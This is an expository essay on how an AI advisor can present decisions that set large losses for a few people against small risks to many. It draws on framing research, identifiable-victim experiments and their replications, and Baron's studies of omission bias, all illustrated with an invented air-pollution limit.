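# How AI advisors should present trade-offs between concentrated and dispersed harms

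## What the trade-off is and which distinctions it contains

Many public and business decisions set a large loss for a few people against a small benefit for each of very many, or the other way round. A *concentrated harm* is large for each of the few people who bear it. A *dispersed harm* falls on many people and causes each only a small loss or a small risk. Pollution limits, mine-safety budgets and factory closures produce both kinds at once. Decision-makers usually start from a summary they did not write, and an AI model may now have written it. Deciding how the model should describe the two sides draws on psychology, moral philosophy, economics and research on the models themselves.

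### The air-limit example

In this invented example, a regional government is considering a tighter limit on an air pollutant. The limit would lower each resident's risk of dying over the next ten years by 4 in a million, which would prevent an expected 8 deaths among the region's 2 million residents. One plant cannot meet the limit and would close. Its 400 workers would each lose $200,000 in lifetime earnings, or $80 million in total.

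Here are two one-sentence summaries of it, both true:

- The limit would prevent about eight deaths in the region over ten years, and one plant would close.
- Four hundred workers would lose $200,000 each so that a resident's ten-year risk of death could fall by 0.0004 percentage points.

An official who read only the sentence about deaths would probably think the limit an easy choice, but the same official might think it a terrible one after reading only the sentence about workers. The sentence about deaths gives the residents' tiny risks as a total of eight lives and the losses of 400 people as "one plant". The sentence about workers gives the loss to one worker and the benefit to one resident. A reader cannot work out either sentence from the other, because the sentence about deaths omits the number of workers and the sentence about workers omits the number of residents.

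### Five distinctions that ordinary talk runs together

People often describe such a case as "real people" against "statistics". This description combines at least five differences between the workers and the residents, all of which happen to occur together in the air-limit example.

| Distinction | The workers' loss, if the limit passes | The deaths, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated or dispersed | $200,000 for each of 400 people | A risk of 4 in a million for each of 2 million |
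| Identified or statistical | The names are on the payroll | Nobody can say which residents will die |
| Certain or probable | Sure for each worker | Very unlikely for any one resident |
| Caused or allowed | The government brings it about by acting | The government lets them happen by not acting |
| Loss or forgone gain | A loss from what the workers now earn | A gain in safety that residents go without |

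They need not line up, and small changes to the example pull them apart.

Concentration depends on how much each person loses, which is easy to confuse with how conspicuous the group is. Suppose that instead of one plant closing, 40 firms lay off ten people each. The group would be less conspicuous, but 400 people would still lose $200,000 each, so the harm would be just as concentrated. If the 40 firms instead had 400 workers each and cut everyone's pay a little, 16,000 people would lose $5,000 each. Spread over all the residents through higher prices, the same $80 million would come to $40 per person.

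The deaths can be concentrated too. Suppose the pollutant settles close to the plant, so that the 8 expected deaths fall among 2,000 neighbours. Each neighbour then faces a risk of 4 in 1,000, a thousand times the original figure. If the plant could clean up for $80 million and recover the money through prices, the few neighbours would have a great deal at stake, while the cost of the cleanup would be spread among many people paying $40 each.

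An *identified person* is someone known, before the decision, to be among those who will gain or lose. A *statistical victim* is someone we expect to be harmed, based on the figures, but cannot name beforehand. To change only this feature for the workers, suppose the region has ten similar plants and the limit will force one of them to close, with later inspections determining which. Four hundred people will still lose $200,000 each, but nobody can name them on the day of the decision.

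The standard philosophical example does not separate identification from concentration. Stefánsson's *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* describes a mine in which one man is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would cut the risk of death for 100 other miners by almost one percentage point each, saving almost one life in expectation. The trapped man is known, and he also bears his risk alone. The paper uses a definition of identified people as "those at high risk of great harm", so the other 100 miners do not count as identified, although the company has all their names.

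The 2 million residents raise a similar puzzle. The legal scholar Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, found two meanings of "statistical life" in the literature on regulation. It can mean a life that some unknown person will lose, or it can mean only a sum of small risks to the members of a population, and no actual life. Under the first meaning, the air limit benefits about eight people, whom nobody can name. Under the second, it benefits all 2 million residents by slightly lowering their risk, and the government could name them. Heinzerling also argues that virtually anyone in danger can be described as an identified individual or as a statistic, depending on how one defines the harm and its cause. In her example, a homeless person is an identified individual if the harm is hunger tonight, but a case of a widespread social problem if the harm is poverty. An advisor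 could likewise present the plant's workers as a statistic, by writing "Regional unemployment would rise by 400", or present the harm from pollution through one named resident with severe asthma.

Whether a harm is certain or probable is a further distinction. As Heinzerling points out, rescuers who went to Turkey after the August 1999 earthquake mostly did not know whom they were digging for, but they had no doubt that the people under the rubble were in grave danger. The people at risk can also be known when the harm is uncertain, as with a named plant that has 800 workers and an even chance of closing. Its expected loss is $80 million, the same as that of the plant in the example.

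Probability also depends on whether one describes the group or the individual. If one of ten plants will close, 400 people are certain to lose their jobs, but each of the 4,000 workers faces only a one-in-ten chance. (If a survey nobody has yet read already settles which plant it will be, that one-in-ten figure reflects only the available evidence, not anything about the plants.) For the deaths, it matters whether the residents' risks are independent or correlated. Bovens applies this distinction in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others* to several real choices of this kind, such as treating Ebola patients or paying for vaccination. If the risks are independent, there is about a 97 percent chance that the extra pollution would cause between 3 and 14 deaths, and about a 1 in 3,000 chance that it would cause none. Now suppose that the risks are correlated because toxicologists disagree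 about the pollutant, and there is an even chance that it is harmless and an even chance that it would cause an expected 16 deaths. The expected number is still 8 and each resident's risk is still 4 in a million, but there is now a 50 percent chance that the limit would save nobody.

Correlation between people's risks can also make a catastrophe more likely, and concentrating the harm can prevent one. In a two-person case from Bovens, either one person is certain to die and the other certain to live, or each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. The second option shares the risk equally, but it is also the only one in which both people can die.

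The next distinction is between causing harm and allowing it. A government that tightens the limit causes the workers' loss, while one that leaves the limit alone allows the deaths from the plant's emissions. The plant's owner, however, causes those deaths by running the plant. An advisor therefore can't tell from the numbers whether a choice causes harm or allows it, and has to know who is asking.

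Causing and allowing also need careful definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot distinguished four relations an agent can have to a harmful sequence of events: starting it, keeping it going when it would have stopped, removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and failing to step in. Foot counted the first two as doing harm and the other two as allowing it. If the strict limit were already in force and the government proposed to relax it, the figures would be the same with the signs reversed. Relaxing the limit would be an action, but it would remove a barrier, so under Foot's scheme the government would still be allowing the deaths.

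The distinction between doing and allowing harm may therefore differ from the one between action and inaction, though philosophers dispute the cases. An actor can spoil a play by staying at home, while a benefactor who telephones to cancel a regular payment may merely let a child starve. The distinction also doesn't depend on certainty, since a poisoner whose doses had a 20 percent chance of failing has still killed the victim. Nor does it depend on intention. A driver who fatally hits someone without noticing has still killed that person, and a government may cause the workers' loss without wanting it.

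The remaining distinction is between a loss and a forgone gain. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) explain in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, often the present state of affairs. A car dealer who adds $200 to the list price and one who withdraws a $200 discount both raise the buyer's price by $200, but buyers are likely to see only the price above list as a loss. Judges make a similar distinction in tort law. In one case that Kahneman and colleagues recount, bales fell from a truck, hit a utility pole and cut the power to a plant. The plant's owner recovered the wages already paid to its employees but not the lost profits.

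The workers' side becomes a forgone gain if the plant has hired its 400 workers but has not yet opened. The limit would cost the same people the same $200,000, just as surely, but they would be missing out on earnings they have never had. The residents' side can change from a gain to the end of a loss without any change in the facts. The limit gives residents extra safety if the reference point is today's air, but it stops an ongoing harm if the reference point is clean air. An advisor often sets the reference point through the choice of verb, for example by writing "save eight lives" (today's air) or "stop causing eight deaths" (clean air).

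### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two ways in which presentation can change what people prefer. *Equivalence framing* describes the same fact in different words. A speaker can report 5 percent unemployment or 95 percent employment. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people, and the same programme can be described as saving 200 of them or as leaving 400 to die. *Emphasis framing* means choosing which true facts to put first, dwell on or leave out. One speaker may present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety, and both considerations are relevant.

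Equivalence frames can also differ in scale, such as per day or per year, or per 100 people or per 10,000 (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). In the air-limit example, eight deaths in ten years is one every fifteen months, and a risk of 4 in a million is 1 in 250,000. One could even say that 1,999,992 of the 2 million residents can expect the limit to make no difference to whether they survive the decade. Brugman cites work by Sher and McKenzie showing that logically equivalent wordings can still convey different information, because a listener may infer from the choice what the speaker favours. For example, a speaker who mentions the third of voters opposed to a policy, and not the two-thirds in favour, may seem to oppose it.

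Still, an advisor can do a good deal about equivalence framing. Anyone can check by arithmetic that two wordings match, and where the choice between them might matter, the advisor can give both in an extra sentence or two. For example, it can give the total and the figure per person, or lives saved and lives lost.

Emphasis framing has no such remedy, because anyone who writes a summary has to choose which facts to include. The official deciding on the air limit might also want to know how old the people likely to die are, how many non-fatal illnesses the limit would prevent, whether the workers could find other jobs, what the closure would do to the town's taxes, and whether another region with dirtier plants would take over the production. Each of these facts is relevant, and each favours one side or could do so. There is no complete list to check the selection against, and a text that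 included everything would no longer be a summary. Brugman also contrasts episodic frames, which follow a single case such as one laid-off fitter, with thematic frames, which give wider context such as regional mortality. An advisor can include both, but must still decide how long each should be.

The line between equivalence framing and emphasis framing is not always sharp. Druckman discusses a borderline case from surveys that asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters, sometimes alone and sometimes after a question about whether Russia should admit American ones. This looks like equivalence framing because the wording of the question never changed. Druckman thinks it is closer to emphasis framing because the earlier question brings to mind fairness between the two countries. An advisor also has to choose whether to mention the eight deaths or the 400 workers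 first, even if the facts and wording stay the same. Experiments can measure whether such choices change the advice that AI models give.

### The advisor's three tasks

An advisor has to report the facts, show which values the choice depends on, and recommend an option if asked. Reporting the facts means stating the size of each harm, per person and in total, and where the case falls on the five distinctions, including any doubt about the science. Mistakes in this part are factual errors, which someone with better data can correct.

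Showing which values decide the matter is a separate task, because two officials could accept every figure in the air-limit example and still disagree. One might add up gains and losses across everybody, which requires some way of comparing deaths with earnings, such as the money values that cost-benefit analysts use. The other might hold that no number of 4-in-a-million risks can justify taking $200,000 from a person. They might also disagree about whether a government is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it allows. The advisor should tell the official which of these questions the choice depends on and which option each answer would lead to.

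An advisor has to take a position on those questions to recommend an option, and an official who asked only for the likely effects has not asked the advisor to do so. Describing the effects and recommending an option are hard to keep separate in practice. Neither of the one-sentence summaries at the start contains a recommendation, but an official who saw only one of them would have a fair idea of which option the advisor preferred.

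## Whether people care more about identified victims

In a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He expected many strangers to mail small donations for her, but hardly react to news that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts would decline and cause a "barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths". Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*, the reported tendency to give more help to a specific victim than to statistical ones. They often cite the real case of Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours in a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations.

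An advisor describing the air limit needs to know how strong this tendency is. If readers respond strongly to names, a summary that mentions one laid-off fitter might tip the decision against the limit. Early experiments seemed to show a large effect, but larger and more recent ones have mostly found little or no effect.

### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, identified four differences between Schelling's girl and the hospital patients. We know more about her, which makes her case more vivid. She will certainly die without the operation. She is already ill, while the hospital deaths lie in the future. And she is the only person in the group at risk, so the money can save the whole group.

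Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of situations that differed, as far as possible, in only one of these respects. Students and shoppers judged how important it was to act. In one version of the questionnaire, 86 people rated the situations one at a time, with the two in each pair kept apart.

| Possible cause | Two situations that differ in it | Which one people rated as more important |
|---|---|---|
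| Vividness | The victim of a road accident is a young secretary on her way to her parents, or just "a person" | Secretary 8, "a person" 13, equal 64 |
| Certainty | Contaminated yogurt will kill exactly 10 of 1,000 buyers, or each buyer has a 1 percent chance of a fatal allergy | Exactly 10 deaths 26, 1 percent chance 6, equal 54 |
| Timing | A pesticide has already poisoned someone, or is about to | Already 12, about to 24, equal 50 |
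| Share of the group at risk | A road-safety programme saves all 25 people who die each year at one interchange, or 25 of the 50,000 who die nationwide | One interchange 44, nationwide 13, equal 29 |

Certainty and the share of the group at risk both shifted the ratings in the expected direction, but only the share still mattered when another 41 people compared the two situations in each pair directly. Of these, 21 preferred the programme at the interchange and 3 the nationwide one, although both plainly saved 25 lives. The preference for preventing certain deaths shrank to 11 against 8, so people would probably not defend it on reflection.

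A follow-up with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport had similar results. Jenni and Loewenstein described a footbridge that would prevent two deaths a year, presented as 2 of the 4 deaths at that junction, 2 of the 112 in the area or 2 of the 1,700 in the state. The larger the total, the lower the priority people gave the footbridge, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Certainty, timing and vividness had no reliable effect.

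Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that the identifiable victim effect might arise entirely because people care more about a harm when it affects a larger share of the group at risk. They also gave reasons for caution. A programme that removes all the danger from one interchange may sound more believable, or better value, than one that slightly reduces danger nationwide. The group at risk can also usually be defined in more than one way. For example, a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population does as much damage as one that kills a tenth of everybody.

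An advisor that states the harms in the air-limit example as proportions also has to choose the comparison group. All 400 workers at the plant would lose their jobs if it closed, but they are only a tiny fraction of the region's workforce. The eight deaths are a tiny fraction of the 2 million residents, but a far larger share of the deaths that the pollutant causes.

### The experiments with money

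Describing a victim also gives information about them, so people may give more because they like secretaries or small children rather than because the victim is identified. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by identifying victims only by number. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, and half then lost everything in a card draw. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, chosen by drawing a number from a bag. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who the other person was. Students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and those who had not gave $2.12.

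Small and Loewenstein then tested the idea in public places around Pittsburgh on 234 people who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. A letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes, described four families in need. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had chosen and $2.33 if it had not, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

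The original air-limit example differs in the same way from the variation in which later inspections decide which of ten plants will close. If Small and Loewenstein are right, people may feel more for the workers at one known plant, even if they never learn the workers' names.

The most famous experiments came next, in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for a survey and handed them a request for donations from Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that their money would go to her. Others read figures on hunger affecting millions of people in four African countries. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.17.

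Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. On average, they then gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia; they gave almost nothing extra to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues found that giving was equally low whether the lesson described people as giving more to individuals or less to statistical victims.

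Statistics also reduced gifts to Rokia without any lesson. In another experiment, with 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 when people were shown Rokia alone, $1.14 when they were shown only statistics, and $1.43 when they were shown both. People who had just done arithmetic also gave Rokia less than people who had just described their feelings, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly differed. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating it for many. They did not claim that $2.83 was too much or $1.17 too little, since there is no correct amount to give.

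The two appeals also differed in what a donor could expect to achieve. One offered a chance to change a child's life, while the other described a crisis in which $5 would make no visible difference. Small and colleagues considered this "drop in the bucket" explanation and thought the arithmetic experiment counted against it. It is still hard to tell how much of the original gap came from Rokia's name and face and how much from the prospect of achieving something.

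Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested the effect of identification separately from the number of victims. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless a hospital raised money for a drug. The sum needed was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. Students who saw a single child's age, name and picture said they would give 84 shekels on average, compared with 47 for a single child about whom they knew nothing. For the group of eight, the corresponding averages were 43 and 44. Students who knew only the single child's age said they would give 26 shekels on average, though this lower figure may have been due to chance.

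Kogut and Ritov also ran a small experiment with real money, in which 78 students gave an average of 6.4 shekels to one identified child and 3.2 to eight identified children. The experiment had no unidentified victims, so it could only show that students gave more to one child than to eight, though many people cite it as proof that the identified-victim effect holds for real donations.

Even at face value, these results give little reason to expect extra sympathy for the 400 workers as a group, because names and pictures didn't increase sympathy for groups in Kogut and Ritov's experiments. The results give more reason to expect it for a single fitter who is profiled.

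### Attempts to repeat the findings

The first pooled estimate, published in 2016, covered 41 comparisons from 13 articles. Identified victims received more help, but the correlation between identification and helping was only 0.05, equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would have been roughly 20 cents in the Rokia experiment, where Small and colleagues observed a gap of $1.66. The average correlation was 0.10 when the identified victim was a single person and -0.09 when the identified victims were a group.

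Even a correlation of 0.05 was probably too high. The three comparisons with the most statistical power showed almost no effect, and the largest, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed the pooled data and found signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. It estimated the average correlation at 0.002.

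Maier and colleagues also ran a new version of the Rokia experiment, with hypothetical donations, and found no effect. By their estimate, identification explained between 0 and 0.3 percent of the variation in how much people said they would give, compared with about 6 percent in the original. The *Sympathy and callousness* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat the original experiment and records it as a failure.

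Kogut and Ritov's second experiment also failed to replicate. The replication had 1,835 participants, compared with 112 in the original. Researchers recruited 2,003 Americans online and excluded some using criteria fixed in advance. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. The average was around $3 in every condition, so identification made no difference for either one child or eight.

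The researchers did find one effect of naming the children. Participants who read that the children were Russian, and saw their Russian names, offered a little less than participants who knew nothing about the children. Readers can infer from a name that someone belongs to another group, which may reduce their sympathy for that person.

*The elusive power of the individual victim* also describes appeals built around one victim that did no better than appeals about many at increasing donations, volunteering or support for a policy. In July 2026, René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam published a working paper that checked which findings about charitable giving replicate. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, lists the identifiable victim effect among those that did not. It had failed in field experiments and in a registered report,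 a format in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results.

Some studies still find an identifiable victim effect. Genevsky, Vastfjall and colleagues found that people gave more to orphans shown in photographs than to orphans shown as silhouettes (*Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*). Sabato and Kogut (2021) found the effect among people in a bad mood but not among people in a good one (*Happy to help—if it’s not too sad*).

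### How much the failures settle

Defenders of the effect can point out that participants in both large repeats only imagined giving money, and people can be generous to everyone when it costs them nothing. In the American repeat, a third or more of participants in one condition offered the full $5, which left little room for a name to raise the average. The 2016 estimate gives this objection some support, because the effect was statistically reliable in experiments with real donations but not in those that asked only about intentions.

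Imaginary money cannot be the whole reason Kogut and Ritov's effect later disappeared, because they had found it using imaginary money. The field experiments in the Amsterdam review also suggest this, since people in the field generally give real money.

The later materials may also have been too weak to move anyone. The American repeat, for example, used slightly distorted versions of the original photographs. But the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* were designed to provoke a stronger reaction, adding written descriptions to the photographs and asking people to picture the child. Participants felt more but were no more willing to donate. In a later experiment in the series, some participants read a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer, and others read a description of the hospital's work. Those who read the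 letter felt stronger emotion but were less willing to give.

The effect might also exist only under particular conditions, such as a bad mood, but researchers who test enough conditions will find some that seem to matter by chance. The 2016 analysis examined 15 conditions, and the only one that clearly mattered was whether the identified victim was alone or in a group. The American repeat then did not find that difference.

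A name or a photograph probably adds very little to the average person's willingness to give. The failed repeats are weaker evidence against two of the older findings. The 2016 estimate left out Small and Loewenstein's experiments because their recipients did not meet its definition of victims, and Jenni and Loewenstein's because they measured opinions rather than giving. The two large repeats also did not vary whether the victim had already been chosen. So people may still care more once the victim has been chosen, though two experiments with 76 and 234 participants are weak evidence for this.

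The number of victims made little difference in either the original experiments or the repeats. Kogut and Ritov's students offered about as much overall for one child as for eight, and so did the Americans. That is odd if people are paying to save lives, because the same drug money would save eight times as many. Giving people figures about results may not increase donations much either. In 2026 Hornsey, Spence and Chapman pooled 124 papers on charitable giving and found that people who rated a cause as effective gave considerably more to it (a correlation of 0.42). But when experimenters manipulated how effective the giving was, the correlation with donations was only 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero.

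### Giving help and imposing losses

Nearly all of this research measures how much of a small sum people would give to a sick or hungry child. The official deciding on the air limit, by contrast, is not spending their own money, and the workers are not asking for help. They will be fine unless the government acts. Signing the order makes 400 people worse off, whereas declining to donate leaves the child's situation unchanged.

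A reader might therefore be unmoved by Rokia's photograph and still find it very hard to put a particular fitter out of work. The opposite is also possible, since adults who lose part of their earnings may attract less sympathy than starving children. In the 2016 estimate, the effect was reliable for children and for victims who weren't responsible for their plight, but not for adults or for people who might be blamed. Small and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and punished them more. So a summary that named the plant's owner as the polluter might turn readers against the plant and its workers' interests.

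The official also sees both sides at once, whereas most participants in the donation experiments saw only one appeal. When Small and colleagues put the figures next to Rokia's story, giving to her fell by almost a dollar. An official who reads about the fitter in one paragraph and the eight deaths in the next is closer to that situation than to the one that made the effect famous. (How well such comparisons work as a remedy is a separate question.)

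One of Jenni and Loewenstein's scenarios comes closer to the air-limit example. Airport visitors read a news story about someone trapped in a collapsed car park after an earthquake. Traffic on a nearby freeway might shake the rubble and put the victim in more danger. Closing the freeway would divert 230,000 cars a day and add an average of an hour and a half to commutes. The choice is between a grave risk to one person and a small harm to each of a very large number. Some readers learned only the victim's sex, others also read about the victim's age, job and family, and a third group saw a picture as well. Support for closing the freeway was about the same in all three groups.

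Every version of this scenario had a real person under the rubble, so Jenni and Loewenstein compared more detail with less, rather than an identified victim with a statistical one. Closing the freeway would also make the victim slightly safer, whereas passing the air limit would harm the workers.

Political campaigners still seem to believe that identified victims persuade people. Jenni and Loewenstein recall the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, in which opponents could point to particular people who would lose their jobs, while supporters could only talk about jobs that would presumably appear somewhere. The two sides in the air-limit example are in almost exactly the same position. The trade agreement's opponents had the better stories, but the example doesn't show whether those stories changed anyone's mind.

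### What an advisor may assume

An advisor should not assume that naming a worker will make the official more likely to save the plant. On average, naming a victim has almost no effect on giving, and nobody has shown that the effect is larger when the decision is whether to impose a loss. So the advisor has no good basis for removing a worker's story as a known source of bias, or for adding an emotional passage about the residents to offset it. If the official does not have the bias, either change would itself tilt the summary.

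Assuming that stories are harmless would be just as risky. Even when the average effect is near zero, readers can react strongly in opposite directions, and the advisor usually doesn't know which kind of reader it is writing for. The official can also learn from an account of a fitter who has a mortgage and no other employer within fifty miles what losing $200,000 means, and this may properly affect the decision. The advisor should then say whether the fitter is typical of the 400, because a reader cannot judge that from one case.

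Warning the official about the identifiable victim effect is a poor solution on either view of the evidence. If the effect is negligible, the warning encourages the official to distrust a reaction that needs no correcting. If Small and colleagues were right, the official may end up caring less about the fitter without caring more about the eight people who would die.

The advisor has better reason to worry about how people respond to numbers. People in these experiments reacted much the same to one sick child as to eight, so an official may not feel the difference between 40 lost jobs and 400, or between one death and eight. This is another reason for the advisor to give totals as well as figures per person.

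## Why people reject reforms that harm some to help more

In his studies, unlike in the donation experiments, the psychologist Jonathan Baron asked people whether they would impose a loss on some to benefit others. Many refused to make one group worse off even when another group would have gained much more than the first lost. The scenarios did not identify any individuals, so sympathy for identified victims cannot explain the refusals.

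Baron argues that people reject these reforms because they follow a simple rule, "do no harm", even when following it does more harm than good. The rule is closely related to *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

### Bean growers and wheat growers

Baron (1993), in *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments*, asked 24 students to imagine being president of a small island. Half the farmers grow beans and half grow wheat, and the two groups are equally needy and deserving. Every farmer earns $30,000. The island's only trading partner makes a final offer that would raise each bean grower's income to $40,000 and change each wheat grower's income to some figure between $20,000 and $40,000. Baron raised that figure in steps of $1,000, and the students said at each step whether they would accept the offer.

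A president who wanted the highest total income would accept any offer that cost the wheat growers less than $10,000 each. The median student accepted only when the wheat growers lost nothing, and rejected even an offer that cost each wheat grower $1,000 and brought each bean grower $10,000.

The students might have been protecting equality, since all the farmers started with the same income. Baron tested this by reversing the offers. The bean growers now earned $40,000 and the wheat growers $20,000. The first offer would have given everyone $30,000, making the groups equal without reducing the total, but 11 of the 24 students rejected it and every other offer in the series. When Baron changed the figures so that the groups never started out equal, the typical answers stayed the same. The students put some value on equality, but they cared more about whether anyone would end up worse off.

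A $1,000 loss could conceivably hurt a farmer more than a $10,000 gain helps one, and Baron had not asked the students about this. He did ask participants in a later series with two groups of farmers (Baron, 1995, *Blind justice*). They judged the loss they refused to impose to be smaller than the benefit they were withholding, so they chose the outcome they themselves considered worse.

Another experiment in the 1993 chapter suggests that people resist change mainly when it would hurt someone. Students acting as a school principal put a value on a flu vaccination programme that would protect boys and girls, sometimes unequally, but leave no group of children worse off. They valued the programme somewhat less if one sex benefited more, but overall it made no difference whether the programme was a new proposal or one already planned that they could cancel.

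### The petrol tax

Baron and Jurney (1993), in *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, looked for the same pattern in votes on public policy. They described six reforms, including compulsory flu vaccination, a ban on television advertising by politicians, and a tax that would double the price of petrol to slow global warming. In one experiment, 39% of 69 participants, mostly students, said they would vote for the petrol tax. Of the rest, Baron and Jurney counted 48% as believing the tax would do more good than harm. Of this 48%, 85% objected that the tax would spread its costs unfairly, 75% that it would make some group worse off, and 35% that it would take away a choice people ought to have.

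These percentages describe only 20 people, and Baron and Jurney inferred their beliefs. Opponents picked their reasons from a list, and Baron and Jurney assumed that anyone who didn't pick the statement that the law would do no more good than harm thought the tax beneficial. When a separate group of 23 people judged the reforms without voting on them, only about a quarter expected the petrol tax to improve matters.

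A follow-up asked 249 people directly whether each reform would do more good than harm. This time 69% said the petrol tax would, and 60% supported it. Across the six reforms, people opposed a reform they considered beneficial in 10% of cases and supported one they considered harmful in about 2%. So people sometimes vote against what they think would be best overall, but probably much less often than the first experiment suggests.

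Baron and Jurney also asked some participants to imagine that the laws had already passed and that opponents wanted to repeal them. Adjusted for how beneficial people thought the laws were, average support was about 67%, compared with 63% when the same laws were new proposals. The status quo had much less influence here than on the island.

### Vaccines that also kill

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, first published in 1990, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill, and participants stated the highest risk of death from the vaccine they would accept. Any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000 would improve the child's chances, but most people answered well below 9, and their average was about 5. A parent who follows that answer would refuse a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000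 and leave the child with the flu risk of 10 in 10,000.

People who played a policy-maker deciding for many children showed the same reluctance. According to Baron (1996), in *Do no harm*, some participants explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but less responsible, or not at all, for deaths from the flu. Such answers may also be linked to what parents actually do. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping-cough vaccine. Parents who showed the bias in their answers were more likely to resist the vaccine for their own children.

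Parents were more reluctant to vaccinate when Ritov and Baron told them that deaths from the vaccine would occur within a particular risk group, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group's members. They were not simply assuming that their own child was in the group.

In *Blind justice*, Baron also asked participants about a vaccine that would greatly reduce deaths in one group and slightly increase them in another of the same size. Again, nobody could find out who was in which group. To use invented figures, suppose that 10 in 10,000 people would die in each group without the vaccine, and that with it 2 would die in one group and 12 in the other. Each person's risk would fall from 10 to 7 in 10,000. Many participants still would not recommend the vaccine, though they liked it better if the same overall improvement was shared equally between the groups.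 Some also refused to lower the cure rate for one group of AIDS patients to raise it by more for another, even though the change would have improved every patient's chances as far as anyone could know.

This is hard to explain as a wish to protect particular people. The vaccine is a good bet from each person's point of view, and only someone who divides the population into groups can see that some lose. An advisor routinely makes such divisions. It could split the air limit's effects by age, district or income, and if it divides the population finely enough, it will find that almost any beneficial policy harms somebody.

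### Dividing harm between one person and several

On the island, the president could avoid harming anyone by declining the offer. In other experiments, someone has to suffer and participants decide who. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 68 people in South Korea repeatedly choose whether to assign a painful cold-water test to one person or to a group of three or four. The one person would always suffer at least as much as each group member, but no more than the group in total. A typical choice might be 60 seconds for one person or 40 seconds for each of three. Participants had been told that other people might really undergo the test as a result of their decisions.

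Participants spared the single person in 59% of choices. When they did, they increased total suffering by about 68 seconds on average. Some choices had a default that would take effect if the participant did nothing, but participants did not generally prefer the default. They were more likely to spare the single person when that was the default, but often intervened to do so when it was not.

Zoh and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices. Nearly everyone gave much more weight to the worst suffering of any one person than to total suffering. People differed more in how much extra suffering they thought one person could reasonably bear. Brain scans of 52 participants linked these two parts of the decision to different regions, and concern for the worst-off person partly involved regions that people use to think about other minds. The scans are evidence that the two considerations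 are separate, but not of how much weight either deserves. The researchers caution that they did not fix the sample size in advance and that the results may not hold in other cultures.

People also try to spread suffering more evenly when they make several decisions about the same people. Bostyn and Roets (2022) ran five studies of repeated dilemmas with 1,890 participants. In one, some participants decided how many of six electric shocks to divert from a group to one individual. About a third (32%) diverted exactly one, which harmed the individual without minimising the total harm or splitting the shocks evenly. Bostyn and Roets concluded that people balance several moral concerns at once. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes an experiment in which each participant faced a real dilemma twice. About a third changed their decision the second time, mainly to share the harm more fairly.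 Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, likewise found that people dividing resources between groups chose equality more often than the highest total.

Zoh and colleagues suggest that many earlier findings about a rule against harming may reflect concern for the worst-off person. This explanation does not fit the island case very well. In the reversed version, the wheat growers were the worst-off group, and the first offer would have raised their income by half. The 11 students who rejected it were protecting the richer group from a loss.

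People may apply the do-no-harm rule when they can avoid causing any harm and compare harms when they can't, which would reconcile the results. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, found evidence for this in six studies with 2,152 participants. In both conditions of one comparison, razing one more acre of rainforest would create farmland to feed 400 more families. 46% of participants chose to raze the acre when the alternative was to raze nothing, but 78% chose to raze a second acre when the alternative already involved razing one.

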